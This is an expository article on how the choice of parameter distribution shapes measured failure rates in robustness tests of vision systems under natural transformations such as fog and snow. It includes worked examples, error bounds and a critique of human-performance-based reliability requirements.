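# Choosing parameter distributions for robustness testing of vision systems under natural image transformations

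## Image transformations, their parameters and what a reliability test averages

A vision system is software, usually a trained neural network, that classifies images, detects objects in them or labels their regions. Cars use such systems to follow lanes, and hospitals use them in diagnosis. The images a system processes in use differ from its training images, for example because fog reduces the contrast, frost covers the lens, the sun is low or the camera is out of focus. Robustness testing measures how often the system fails under such changes.

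Testers can't photograph every street in every kind of weather, so they usually alter ordinary photographs by computer. Such an alteration is called an image transformation. Each transformation has a setting, called the transformation parameter, such as the density of the fog or the number of grey levels added to every pixel. Testers have to choose which settings to try and how often to try each, and the measured failure rate depends on that choice as well as on the system.

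### From one altered image to a failure rate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, write a transformation as T(x, c), where x is the original image and c is the parameter. In a single trial, the tester picks an image x, draws a value of c from a parameter distribution P, computes the altered image x′ = T(x, c), runs the system on x′ and checks the output.

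The check has two common forms. If the true label is known, the tester compares the output with it. Otherwise the tester compares the output on x′ with the system's own output on x, which needs no labels but passes a system that makes the same mistake on both. The two forms can give different results. In a toy example from Hu and colleagues, the image classifier ResNet50 is right on one in three of the original images and one in three of the brightness-shifted versions, so its accuracy is unchanged, but one in six of its predictions has changed. The tester therefore has to decide what counts as a failure before considering parameters.

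If we hold c fixed and repeat the trial over many images, the share of failures is r(c). As a function of c, r is the system's response curve. For individual images, failures do not always increase steadily with the strength of the transformation, such as the thickness of fog. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) examined which settings made a small classifier called MobileNet change its label. On one test image, smoothing tended to change the label when the smoothing window was wider than six pixels, while the brightness shifts that changed the label followed no obvious pattern.

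A test that draws c from P measures the average height of the response curve, with P supplying the weights:

R(P) = ∫ r(c) dP(c)

If the tester uses a short list of settings instead of a continuous range, the integral becomes a sum of the failure rates at each setting, weighted by the probability of that setting. Suppose a system fails on 2% of images in light fog, 10% in moderate fog and 50% in dense fog. With equal weights, its measured failure rate is about 21%. With weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, it is 3.2%. The system and the images are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the weights the tester chose.

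In practice, testers rarely write the integral down. They draw settings at random and divide the number of failures by the number of trials. This fraction converges on R(P), where P is the distribution the random-number call samples from. The weights are easy to overlook because they may be set by one line of code or by a default in someone else's library.

The value of r(c) depends on the images tested as well as on the system. Hu and colleagues point out that brightening hides objects in an already bright picture but reveals them in a dark one. Their formal set-up draws the image and the parameter independently, multiplying the probability of x by the probability of c. But in reality, fog is more common on some roads and at some hours than at others. If those roads are also harder for the system, a test that adds fog to randomly chosen scenes will get the average wrong even with the right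 frequencies of fog.

### Which transformations, which range, which weights

Choosing P involves three decisions that test reports often don't separate: which transformations to include, what range of c to allow for each, and how to distribute probability over that range.

Hu and colleagues began with 50 transformations from two software collections and kept the 45 that matched an entry in CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong between a light source and a vision algorithm. Removing those that could not produce a continuous range of images left 31. They then took one transformation per checklist entry, which left eight: colour shift, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise. The procedure is systematic, but the final list contains no rain, fog or falling snow. Anyone testing a car for a wet climate would have to add them back,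 because no choice of weights over the eight would make up for leaving them out.

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) selected alterations by a different criterion. They collected 38 kinds from the literature and kept 32. They dropped mirror images and large rotations, for example, because even a person could not work out a valid driving command from the result.

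To set the range, they turned up each alteration until they could no longer understand the scene, and took the level just before that point as the maximum. This is a judgement by eye, though a reasonable one. They then divided the range into five uniform steps, much as the widely used five-level corruption benchmarks do. Hu and colleagues sampled from a uniform distribution.

The range is formally part of the distribution, since P puts no probability outside it, but the range and the weights should be treated separately because different arguments support them. The upper end of the range depends on what the tester thinks the system ought to cope with, while the weights depend on how much the tester thinks each condition should count. A tester can have good reasons for the first and still be guessing at the second. Their effects also differ, since extending the range to include very dense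 fog leaves R(P) nearly unchanged if that fog gets almost no weight.

The stretched range would matter a great deal in worst-case testing, where the tester drops the weights and looks for any setting in the range that makes the system fail. Pei and colleagues call a classifier "k-safe" on an image x if, for every c in the range, its first choice of label for T(x, c) is among its top k labels for x. Adversarial testing is a special case in which T(x, c) = x + c and c is a pattern of pixel changes, of limited size, that an attacker designs. Because one bad setting is enough, the share of images that fail somewhere in the range cannot be lower than the highest point of the response curve, which cannot be lower than R(P). The gap can be large. MobileNet classifies 70.7% of unaltered test images correctly, but when Pei and colleagues ran it on 100,000 images under median smoothing, its label stayed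 the same at all four permitted window sizes for only 28.5% of them. Worst-case testing doesn't require the tester to decide how often each setting occurs. However, it counts an image that fails at one setting in a thousand the same as an image that fails at all of them, and its result depends on where the range stops.

### Operating conditions and their frequencies

Engineers had terms for both the range and the weights well before anyone applied them to neural networks. For automated vehicles the range has a standard name, the operational design domain or ODD. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, repeats the June 2018 wording of SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation: the ODD is the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" (or a feature of one) "is specifically designed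 to function". The conditions can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and on the kinds of road and traffic. (The current edition of the standard is SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), so the quoted words carry the date 2018.)

An ODD is a set of operating conditions, so it can include fog without specifying how often fog occurs. The frequencies come from the operational profile, an idea from software engineering. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define it as the specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies in use. They recommend selecting test cases in proportion to those frequencies. If the selection is strictly random, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate users see in the field.

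When P equals the operational profile, R(P) is the failure rate to expect in service. With any other P, R(P) is still an average, but the tester has to explain what it is an average of. Two cars with the same ODD can have quite different operational profiles, for example if one spends its winters on a foggy coast and the other in a desert.

### How early test methods fixed their ranges and sampling rules

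Three methods from 2017 to 2020 show how researchers handled these choices when the field was young. The methods had different aims, and none was designed mainly to justify a parameter distribution.

VeriVis, a tool built by Pei and colleagues, checks every distinct image a transformation can produce within a given range, instead of sampling. Pixel values are whole numbers, so even a continuously varying rotation angle produces only finitely many distinct images. For a picture 224 pixels square, rotations of up to 2 degrees either way give 95,496 settings to check, and brightness shifts between −100 and +100 give 200. This method requires no distribution, but it does require a range, and Pei and colleagues had to supply one for nearly every transformation, such as a contrast gain between 0.5 and 2 or a change of scale of at most 1%. The results are sensitive to these bounds. On a network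 that predicts steering angles, widening the permitted rotation from 2 degrees to 3 more than doubled the average number of violations per image, from 1,360.5 to 3,573.1.

Comparing systems by such counts also reintroduces weights, because a count of violations gives every distinct output image equal weight. Pei and colleagues note that the angles at which a rotated image changes need not be evenly spaced, so equal weight per distinct image is not the same as equal weight per degree.

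Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, tried to test models on naturally occurring changes. They took frames from ordinary YouTube videos and, for each one, extracted the five frames before and the five after, at 15 frames per second. They then measured how often a model that classified the central frame correctly also got a neighbouring frame right. The parameter is elapsed time, up to a third of a second, rather than the severity of a chosen effect such as fog. The mix of movement, blur and shifting light depends on the videos.

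This gets closer to real frequencies than a synthetic test does, and the results also bear on the choice between average-case and adversarial testing. Gu and colleagues measured the distance between two frames as the largest change in any pixel value. Among pairs where the model got the first frame right and the second wrong, fewer than 0.01% were within a distance of 16, the limit typically used in adversarial work. A search within that limit would have missed almost all the failures they saw.

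How well robustness to an image transformation predicted robustness to video also depended on the transformation. Across 24 trained models, robustness to video correlated with robustness to small image shifts at 0.97, to colour saturation at 0.96, to Gaussian noise at 0.65 and to pixelation at −0.1, so ranking the models by pixelation would not have predicted their ranking on video.

Even so, Gu and colleagues had to make sampling decisions. They chose the frame rate and the number of neighbours, and averaged each model's results over five strengths, giving a gap of one frame the same weight as a gap of five. The rest of the sampling depended on which videos were in the collection. Weather hardly changes within a third of a second, so a test built this way provides little information about robustness to fog or snow, however natural its images are.

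Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, looked for individual images on which a network is fragile. Their measure, neighbor accuracy, is the share of correct classifications across an image and its randomly generated variants, which equals one minus the average failure rate for that image. They call an image a "weak" point if its neighbor accuracy falls below a chosen threshold, 0.75 in their main example.

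For image classification, they rotated each picture by a random angle of up to 30 degrees either way and shifted it by up to 3 pixels in each direction, following earlier work by Logan Engstrom and colleagues. For networks that steer a car, they used an off-the-shelf image package to add rain to half of the variants and fog to the other half, with the rain type set to "heavy" and everything else at its default. Only the original frame had no added weather. They counted an output as correct if the steering angle stayed within a threshold of the original. An even split between rain and fog may be adequate for finding fragile images, but the label "weak" depends on the proportions. If they changed, a frame on which the network handles rain well and fog badly could fall on either side of 0.75.

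VeriVis rotated its images by 2 degrees, and Zhong and colleagues rotated theirs by up to 30. The smaller figure could suit a camera fixed to a car, and the larger one perhaps a hand-held camera. R(P) can be calculated for any distribution the tester chooses, including any split between rain and fog, so the weights need a justification from outside the formula.

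## How the assumed distribution changes the measured reliability

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the effect of the weights with a hypothetical program that tells dogs from cats. It is right on 95% of cat pictures and 85% of dog pictures. The supplier has promised a customer 90% accuracy, and the customer hires two testers, who each collect 1,000 pictures. One tester uses 100 dogs and 900 cats and measures 94% accuracy. The other uses 900 dogs and 100 cats and measures 86%.

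Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a random thousand pictures would show roughly 429 dogs and 571 cats, and the program would be right on 90.7% of them. The supplier has therefore kept the promise, but one tester would report a breach despite counting correctly. Either tester could have reached 90.7% by reweighting the results to the German proportions. That figure still assumes that people photograph dogs and cats in proportion to their numbers, and they may photograph their cats more often than their dogs.

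When a tester compares two systems, the weights can also change which one comes out ahead.

### Two systems in two regions

The following example uses invented figures. A tester has tested two vision systems in four bands of visibility, which is the greatest distance at which a person can make out a dark object. The three bands below 1,000 m count as fog. Region A is mostly clear, and region B is a foggy coast.

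| Visibility | System 1 fails on | System 2 fails on | Frequency in region A | Frequency in region B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 1,000 m | 1% | 0.5% | 98.5% | 85% |
| 200 to 1,000 m | 3% | 4% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 50 to 200 m | 15% | 25% | 0.25% | 4% |
| below 50 m | 60% | 70% | 0.05% | 1% |

For System 1 in region A, the weighted sum is:

0.985 × 1% + 0.012 × 3% + 0.0025 × 15% + 0.0005 × 60% = 1.09%

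The other combinations work the same way. "Equal weights" means that each band supplies a quarter of the test images.

| Weights | System 1 | System 2 | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19.75% | 24.88% | System 1 |
| Region A | 1.09% | 0.64% | System 2 |
| Region B | 2.35% | 2.53% | System 1 |

A buyer in region A who relied on the equal-weights test would choose System 1 and get about 70% more failures than with System 2. A buyer in region B would correctly choose System 1 but expect a failure rate eight times too high. If a regulator allowed a failure rate of at most 2%, both systems would pass in region A and fail in region B.

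The ranking changes because the failures come from different visibility bands. In region A, clear air accounts for 90% of System 1's failures, and System 2 fails half as often in clear air. In region B, visibility below 200 m occurs 5% of the time but accounts for about half of System 1's failures. If every band is weighted equally, the densest fog alone accounts for three quarters of System 1's failures. For a company operating in both regions, the two systems would be equally reliable if about 72% of its driving were in region B.

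### When the weights make no difference

System 1 fails less often than System 2 in all three fog bands, so no choice of weights could put System 2 ahead in a fog-only test. In general, if one system's response curve is at or below the other's at every c in the tested range, its average is at or below the other's for every P. If the curves cross, each system has the lower average under some distribution, such as one that puts all the weight on a setting where that system does better.

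The measured failure rate can change with the assumed distribution even when the ranking of systems does not. System 1's failure rate in fog alone is 6.9% with region A's mix of light and dense fog, 10% with region B's and 26% with equal weights. The failure rate is independent of the weights only if the response curve is flat, meaning that the system fails equally often at every fog density.

Response curves of real systems do cross. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 image classifiers on generated images. For each object class and effect, they trained a small add-on to the image generator and scaled it to control the effect's strength. They covered six effects of weather or dirty air, such as snow and smog, and eight of artistic style, with 32,028 images at each strength.

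In the painting style, a standard vision transformer (a common type of neural network) did better than the other architectures at low strength and worse at high strength. In the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every strength. Dünkel and colleagues counted two models as tied when their one-sigma error ranges overlapped. That is a lenient standard for calling two models different, so chance may explain some of the smaller changes in ranking. Vehicles also don't encounter the painting style on the road, though the researchers found changes in ranking for other effects too.

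One study trained the classifier ResNet-50 on real photographs and tested it on generated snow, rain and fog. Its accuracy stayed near 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, with the largest drop in fog. A test that stopped at 1.5 would have given about 95% however the assumed distribution weighted the strengths, and would have missed the strengths at which the classifier starts to fail.

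Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at several transformation strengths instead of one combined score. This lets readers apply their own weights. I expect most testers could do this with little extra work, since they already have the separate results. But a buyer choosing between two systems whose accuracy curves cross still has to decide how much each strength counts.

### A limit on how far two results can differ

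A tester who knows roughly how far apart two distributions are can bound the error in measured reliability that comes from choosing the wrong one. The usual measure is the total variation distance, δ. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. For outcomes grouped into bands, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in frequency. Between regions A and B, the differences are 13.5, 8.8, 3.75 and 0.95 percentage points, which sum to 27, so δ = 0.135. This is also the difference in how often the regions have any fog, 15% against 1.5%.

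The limit follows in three steps. For two distributions P and Q over the same bands, the difference between the results is

R(Q) − R(P) = Σ r(c) [Q(c) − P(c)]

Both sets of frequencies add up to 1, so the bands that gain weight gain δ in total and the others lose δ. Let r₊ be the average failure rate over the weight gained and r₋ the average over the weight lost. Then

R(Q) − R(P) = δ (r₊ − r₋)

Neither average can lie outside the range of the response curve, and therefore

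|R(Q) − R(P)| ≤ δ (max r − min r)

The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) contains a proof that also covers continuous parameters, and a proof that, for any two distributions, some response curve reaches the limit. A tester can therefore tighten the limit only by knowing more about the curve.

System 1's failure rates run from 1% to 60%, a spread of 59 points. The limit is therefore 0.135 × 59, or about 8 points, while the actual difference between the regions is 1.26. The limit is much higher than the difference because it allows for all the shifted weight moving from clear air to the densest fog. Most of it moves to light fog, where System 1 fails on only 3% of images, and r₊ is about 10% instead of 60%. With dogs and cats, the limit is exact because weight taken from one animal can only go to the other. The testers' samples are 0.8 apart and the accuracies differ by 10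 points, which gives a limit of 8 points, and the results differ by 8.

The tester can apply the same limit to rankings by using the difference between the two response curves. System 2's failure rate minus System 1's is −0.5, 1, 10 and 10 points in the four bands, a spread of 10.5. In region A, System 2's overall failure rate is 0.45 points lower. Dividing 0.45 by 10.5 gives 0.043, so System 2 stays ahead under every distribution less than 0.043 away from region A's. A buyer who is confident that at most 4% of the weight in the weather figures is in the wrong bands can choose System 2 without better data.

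Total variation distance doesn't help compare a few fixed settings with a continuous range, because it is always 1, the maximum, however closely the settings are spaced. Gibbs and Su also describe the Wasserstein distance, which measures both how much probability has to move along the scale and how far. If the failure rate never changes by more than L points per unit of c, the failure rates measured under two distributions differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between them.

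If one test uses levels 1 to 5 equally and another draws uniformly between 0.5 and 5.5, turning one distribution into the other moves probability by a quarter of a level on average. If the result changes by at most 8 points per level (L = 8), the two tests therefore agree to within 2 points. This bound is less useful for curves with sudden jumps, because L is then large. Dünkel and colleagues found that failures built up gradually with snow, but in the cartoon style most began around a strength of 1.5.

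### Construct, internal and external validity

Whether a distribution is a good choice depends on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies ideas from psychological testing to machine learning and treats validity as a property of the conclusion, not of the test. If the test images are independent of the model, drawn at random from one distribution and numerous enough, the score estimates the expected error under that distribution. Any wider conclusion needs further assumptions, which the researcher should state and support with evidence. Where the evidence is weak, the researcher should narrow the conclusion.

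A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. In region A, System 2 is more reliable than System 1 overall, but in that region's fog it fails on 9.7% of images, compared with 6.9% for System 1. Both comparisons use the same measurements and weather data. "Reliability in fog" and "reliability in region A" are different quantities, so measuring them requires different distributions.

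Sometimes an average failure rate is the wrong measure, whatever distribution is assumed. Wiesbrock describes a railway system that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average failure rate is about one in 100 million, and the system appears to meet the requirement. The requirement should hold for each group separately, so the tester has to report each group's failure rate.

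Internal validity concerns whether the test's own assumptions produce the result. Hu and colleagues list their uniform parameter distribution as a threat to internal validity, noting that heavy snow may matter less for cars in the tropics than elsewhere. A tester can check for this problem by recalculating the result under other plausible distributions. The result in the fog example fails this check because which system is better depends on the distribution.

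Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, ran such a comparison on a classifier of pedestrian attributes. The developer reported an accuracy of about 0.955. Test sets that covered combinations of attributes uniformly gave significantly different figures. Matching the frequency of each attribute brought the results much closer to the developer's figure, whether the frequencies came from the dataset or from the researchers' estimates. Using a probabilistic model that also captured how attributes occur together brought them closer still.

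This is good evidence that the choice of test cases changes the measured accuracy. It is weaker evidence about accuracy in use, because the researchers drew their test images from the training data and used the developer's figure as the reference.

Published comparisons often change several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of how the settings are weighted. In Hu and colleagues' results for JPEG compression, a classifier called RLAT ranked first of seven on a benchmark with five fixed settings, but fifth when they sampled the settings uniformly. They also changed the tested range and scored the classifiers by loss of accuracy instead, so the weighting may explain only part of the drop.

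A test result is externally valid if it holds in actual use. This depends on the assumed distribution, because a failure rate measured with region A's weather does not hold in region B. It also requires the response curve to carry over, meaning that the system fails as often in real fog as in simulated fog of the same density.

Dünkel and colleagues found that ResNet-50 was more accurate on their generated images of bad weather, at every strength they tried, than on real photographs of bad weather. Averaging over those strengths, however they were weighted, would therefore still have overestimated the accuracy on the real photographs. They suspect that the real photographs also differed in image quality, size and noise.

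## Test ranges set by human performance, and the assumption of uniform parameters

Every test needs an upper limit on how strongly it alters an image, and testers have mostly set that limit by habit or by eye. Hu and colleagues instead measured it by showing altered photographs to about 2,000 people and estimating how strong each alteration could become before people's answers got worse. They then required vision systems to handle alterations up to that strength. Testers who adopt such a limit can explain why the tested range stops where it does. But Hu and colleagues simply assumed that every parameter value within the range was equally likely.

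### Measuring visual change

A human limit is hard to state as a parameter value, because the same brightness shift can hide a car in one photograph and reveal it in another. In the earlier paper *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by searching for a separate limit for each picture. They added noise to a street scene and used a visibility score to find the point at which a person would notice it. Noise with a variance of up to 0.067 stayed invisible by that score, but a variance of only 0.001 was enough to make the object detector YOLO v4 mistake a sign for a traffic light.

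Most bad weather is visible, however, so the 2022 method needed a scale that also covered visible changes. Hu and colleagues built one from two existing image-quality scores and called it visual change, Δv. VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio) estimates whether a person could see any difference between the original x and the altered image x′, and is infinite if not. VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It equals 1 for an image as good as the original, lies between 0 and 1 for a degraded one, and exceeds 1 if the alteration improves the picture. The definition is:

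Δv(x, x′) = 0, if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

Invisible changes and improvements therefore count as no change. In an example with artificial frost, Hu and colleagues give a Δv of 0.005 for a barely altered picture, 0.71 for a clearly frosted but recognisable one, and 0.96 for one that people can't recognise.

They preferred VIF to a plain measure of pixel differences because it had come closest to people's opinions in earlier comparisons of quality scores. However, VIF only suits changes that weaken the image locally or add noise, such as blur or a loss of contrast. It doesn't suit rotation, which moves the visual information without destroying it, so this method cannot supply a human limit for rotated images.

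### Selecting transformations from a hazard checklist

Hu and colleagues chose their eight transformations with the help of CV-HAZOP, a checklist by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues. HAZOP is a method safety engineers use to analyze hazards in complex systems. An analyst lists the parts of a system and the properties of each part, then combines every property with guide words such as "no", "less" or "other than" and asks what each combination would mean.

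Zendel and colleagues applied this to the path that light takes from its source, through the air and off an object, to the camera and the algorithm. They combined 52 properties with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. After a year's work they had 947 meaningful entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings. For example, combining the "transparency" of the air with "less" gives fog.

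Hu and colleagues kept 954 of the 1,470 entries in their source list. They removed entries about the algorithm, which no change to the image can represent, and entries about the number of cameras. They also removed entries about time, so the method does not cover a flickering lamp. Defocus blur is one transformation that qualified, because it matches entry 1018, on camera focus.

The checklist includes a reason for testing a transformation but not how often it occurs, so frost qualifies on the same grounds for a car in Norway as for one in Nigeria. Later in 2022, Hu, Marsso and colleagues devoted a separate paper, *What to Check*, to selecting transformations systematically.

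### Correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation

Hu and colleagues state two requirements, one for each way of checking an output. Correctness-preservation needs true labels. If m is the system's accuracy and t_c is the human limit for correct answers, the requirement is:

m(altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original images)

For prediction-preservation, s is the share of images on which the system gives the same output before and after the alteration, and t_p is the human limit for keeping the same answer:

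s(altered images with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(altered images with Δv ≤ ε)

The right-hand side uses barely altered images because the originals would always score 100% against themselves, and that target may be impossible to meet. To set ε, the tester ranks the altered images by visual change and takes a low percentile (Hu and colleagues used the fifth).

Neither requirement allows any loss of performance inside the human-tolerated range, which becomes important in the check.

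### The experiment with people

The participants were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of visual noise, and then chose between "car" and "not car". The short exposure and the mask limit how long the brain can process the picture, and Hu and colleagues considered this a fairer comparison with a neural network. Qualification tests and sanity checks filtered out people who had misunderstood the task or were answering carelessly.

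For each of the eight transformations, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They drew the parameter values from a uniform distribution. Five people judged each image, which gave 40,000 answers each for the altered and original images. A smaller experiment used four transformations and low-resolution pictures from another collection, CIFAR-10.

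The researchers then grouped the pairs into equal-width intervals of Δv, smoothed the results and compared people's performance in each interval with their performance on the originals. They used a one-sided binomial test, which gives the probability of at least this many mistakes occurring by chance if performance had not changed. The threshold is the visual change at which the drop in performance becomes statistically significant.

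| Transformation | t_c, ImageNet | t_p, ImageNet | t_c, CIFAR-10 | t_p, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |

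Most of the ImageNet thresholds are high. People could still tell cars from other things after defocus blur had removed nearly all the visual information that VIF measures. A harder task, such as judging which way a pedestrian is facing, would probably give lower thresholds.

For contrast on ImageNet, people's answers began to change at 0.28, but their accuracy did not measurably fall until 0.77. With only two possible answers, every changed answer turns a right one into a wrong one or the reverse, so between those points the two kinds of change must roughly have cancelled out. Part of the change is also ordinary disagreement between people, because no participant saw two versions of the same picture and the human figure for prediction-preservation therefore compares different people's answers. The baseline contains the same disagreement, but it comes from only about 50 pairs per transformation,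 the least-altered 5%. On CIFAR-10 the two contrast thresholds fall in the opposite order, so I wouldn't read much into the 0.28 figure.

Hu and colleagues checked whether the thresholds depended on the particular images by repeating the analysis on two random subsets, each with 60% of the images. The fitted curves agreed with the curve for the full set, but this is a lenient check because each subset is part of that set. The thresholds change with the type of image, as the frost figures of 0.84 and 0.61 show, and Hu and colleagues say that a new task or a new kind of image requires new human data.

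### Checking a vision system against the human limit

To check a system, the tester draws batches of original images at random, with replacement, and alters each image with a random parameter value that keeps Δv within the threshold. This is a form of the bootstrap, a method that estimates the uncertainty of a result by resampling the data. For each batch the tester computes the accuracy on the originals and on the altered images. The difference between the two averages is the reliability distance, Δm = m₀ − m_t, and the batches also give its standard deviation:

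σ = √(σ₀² + σ_t²)

The system meets the requirement with 95% confidence if Δm + 1.645σ ≤ 0. For prediction-preservation, the calculation is the same with s in place of m.

For the classifier ResNet50 under Gaussian noise, Hu and colleagues used 200 batches of 50 images and found Δm = 0.0045 and σ = 0.0061. The sum is 0.0145, which is above zero, so ResNet50 failed. None of the 13 classifiers they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence.

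That result is weaker evidence about the classifiers than it seems. With σ at 0.0061, ResNet50 could pass only if it were a percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on the originals. Its accuracy on the originals was 99.53%, so it would have needed about 100.5% on the noisy ones. It could not pass the prediction-preservation check for the same reason. Running more batches would not reduce σ, which measures the spread between batches of 50, but using larger batches would. Even with larger batches, a system that performed equally well on both sets would usually fail, because the check requires confidence that it loses nothing. A tester can avoid this by stating an acceptable loss in advance. With an allowance of 1.5 percentage points, ResNet50 would have passed the accuracy check.

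The ImageNet classifiers lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy. Losses were larger on CIFAR-10, where the classifier RLAT fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes. Several ImageNet classifiers had a negative reliability distance for prediction-preservation, meaning that they kept slightly more of their predictions across the tolerated range than on barely altered images. The classifiers date from 2021 or earlier, so these figures are best read as a demonstration of the method.

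### From classification to object detection

A car also needs to know where things are. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, extended the method to object detection by splitting it into finding an object and naming it. Precision, the share of reported objects that are correct, splits in the same way:

precision of detection = precision of finding × precision of naming what was found

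If a detector meets the requirement for each part, it meets the requirement for the whole. It can also meet the requirement for the whole while failing it for one part, since a gain in the other part may make up for the loss.

Scoring finding and labeling separately can reveal differences that a combined score hides. When the researchers tested two detectors on pictures of people, both had an average precision of 0.39. They also scored how far each detector met the requirements, on a scale from 0 to 1. One scored 0.77 for finding people and 0.84 for labeling them, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. A designer who mainly wants to avoid missing pedestrians might reasonably prefer the second.

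The human limit is also more complicated for detectors, because they can miss objects as well as report false ones. *Reliability Requirements*, a page on the project's website, describes separate limits for precision and for recall (the share of real objects found), and the method uses the smaller one. According to *Download DecompoVision*, the project's software draws 50 batches of 200 images by default, which would roughly halve the spread between batches compared with the earlier setting. *Human Experiment* records that the project's human trials covered only frost and brightness, so the human limit for detecting objects in rain, fog or falling snow was still unmeasured.

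### Where the parameter distribution enters

The uniform distribution affects the method twice, once in the experiment with people and once in the check of the system.

In the human experiment, the parameter distribution determines how many answers fall in each interval of visual change (Δv). Equal steps in the parameter do not produce equal steps in Δv, so some intervals receive many images and others few. This affects the threshold, because a statistical test with little data can miss a real drop in human performance.

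Suppose that people get 95% of the originals right and that the researchers sort the 5,000 answers for one transformation into 40 intervals. An even spread would put 125 answers in each interval, and the test would detect a drop once 11 of them were wrong, an accuracy of about 91%. In an interval with only 25 answers, it would take four wrong answers, an accuracy of 84%. If people's true accuracy at that level had fallen to 90%, the test would detect the drop about 72% of the time with 125 answers and about 24% of the time with 25. Smoothing across intervals reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Thin sampling therefore tends to push the threshold up, so the system must handle changes that people don't tolerate.

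With several parameters, the distribution also determines the mix of images at each degree of visual change. Artificial snow might have one parameter for the size of the flakes and another for their number. A few large flakes and many small ones could both give a Δv of 0.6. If people are right on 97% of the images with large flakes and 89% of those with small flakes, an equal mix gives 93%, below the 95% they achieve on the originals. A mix of nine to one in favour of large flakes gives 96.2%, above the 95%. Changing the mix could therefore move the threshold even if people's eyesight stayed the same.

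The system's sensitivity to this mix may differ from people's. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset with graded fog, compares object detection with two image-quality scores, PSNR and SSIM. One dehazing method produced images that differed greatly from the clean originals but had the strong contrast that the detector relied on. VIF is a different score, so this isn't direct evidence against Δv, but it suggests that images with the same quality score can differ in how hard they are for a network.

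Hu and colleagues defend uniform sampling because it covers many combinations of parameters, unlike benchmarks that use a few fixed settings. This is a good argument for the human experiment, where the aim is to have enough images at every degree of change, but a weaker one for the check, which averages over all those degrees.

The formal definition and the sampling procedure also weight the photographs slightly differently. Suppose half the originals are dark and half are bright, and brightening stays within the human limit at every setting for the dark ones but at only half the settings for the bright ones. The definition keeps every pair of photograph and setting within the limit, so two thirds of the pairs would come from dark photographs. The procedure picks the photographs first and then finds a permitted setting for each, so the split stays even. A system that performs worse on bright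 scenes would therefore score higher under the definition.

For prediction-preservation, the parameter distribution also changes the standard the system has to meet. Because ε is a percentile of the visual change in the altered images, drawing mostly strong alterations raises ε. The images counted as "barely altered" are then harder, so the system probably keeps fewer of its answers on them, which lowers the standard.

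### How the weights decide a pass or a failure

If the requirement allows no loss of accuracy, a system that is never more accurate on altered images than on the originals passes only if it loses no accuracy at any degree of change with nonzero weight. The sizes of those weights don't affect whether it passes, but they do affect the reliability distance, which Hu and colleagues used to rank the classifiers. If the requirement allows some loss, as a practical one has to, the sizes also affect whether a system passes.

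Take an invented classifier that is right on 99% of images in mild snow and 90% in severe snow. Both kinds of snow are within the human-tolerated range, and the system has to reach 98%. If the test gives them equal weight, the result is

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 90% = 94.5%

and the system fails. If 95% of the snow is mild and 5% is severe, the result is

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 90% = 98.55%

and it passes. The verdict changes when severe snow makes up one ninth of the total, or about 11%. A uniform distribution gives the first result if mild and severe snow take up equal stretches of the parameter scale, which depends on how the programmer wrote the snow effect.

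This problem is behind Hu and colleagues' caveat about heavy snow in the tropics. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on robustness over the whole scale of visual change, makes the opposite point about the Arctic, where a tester might want to give heavy snow more weight. Neither paper works out what those weights should be.

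Realistic weights can also hide a failure. Severe snow is within the human-tolerated range because people do as well on snowy images as on clear ones. The invented system gets one in ten of the severe snow images wrong and still passes under the 95:5 mix. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that a system should see whatever a person can see. It happens because Hu and colleagues check for a drop in human performance interval by interval, but judge the system on its average over the whole range.

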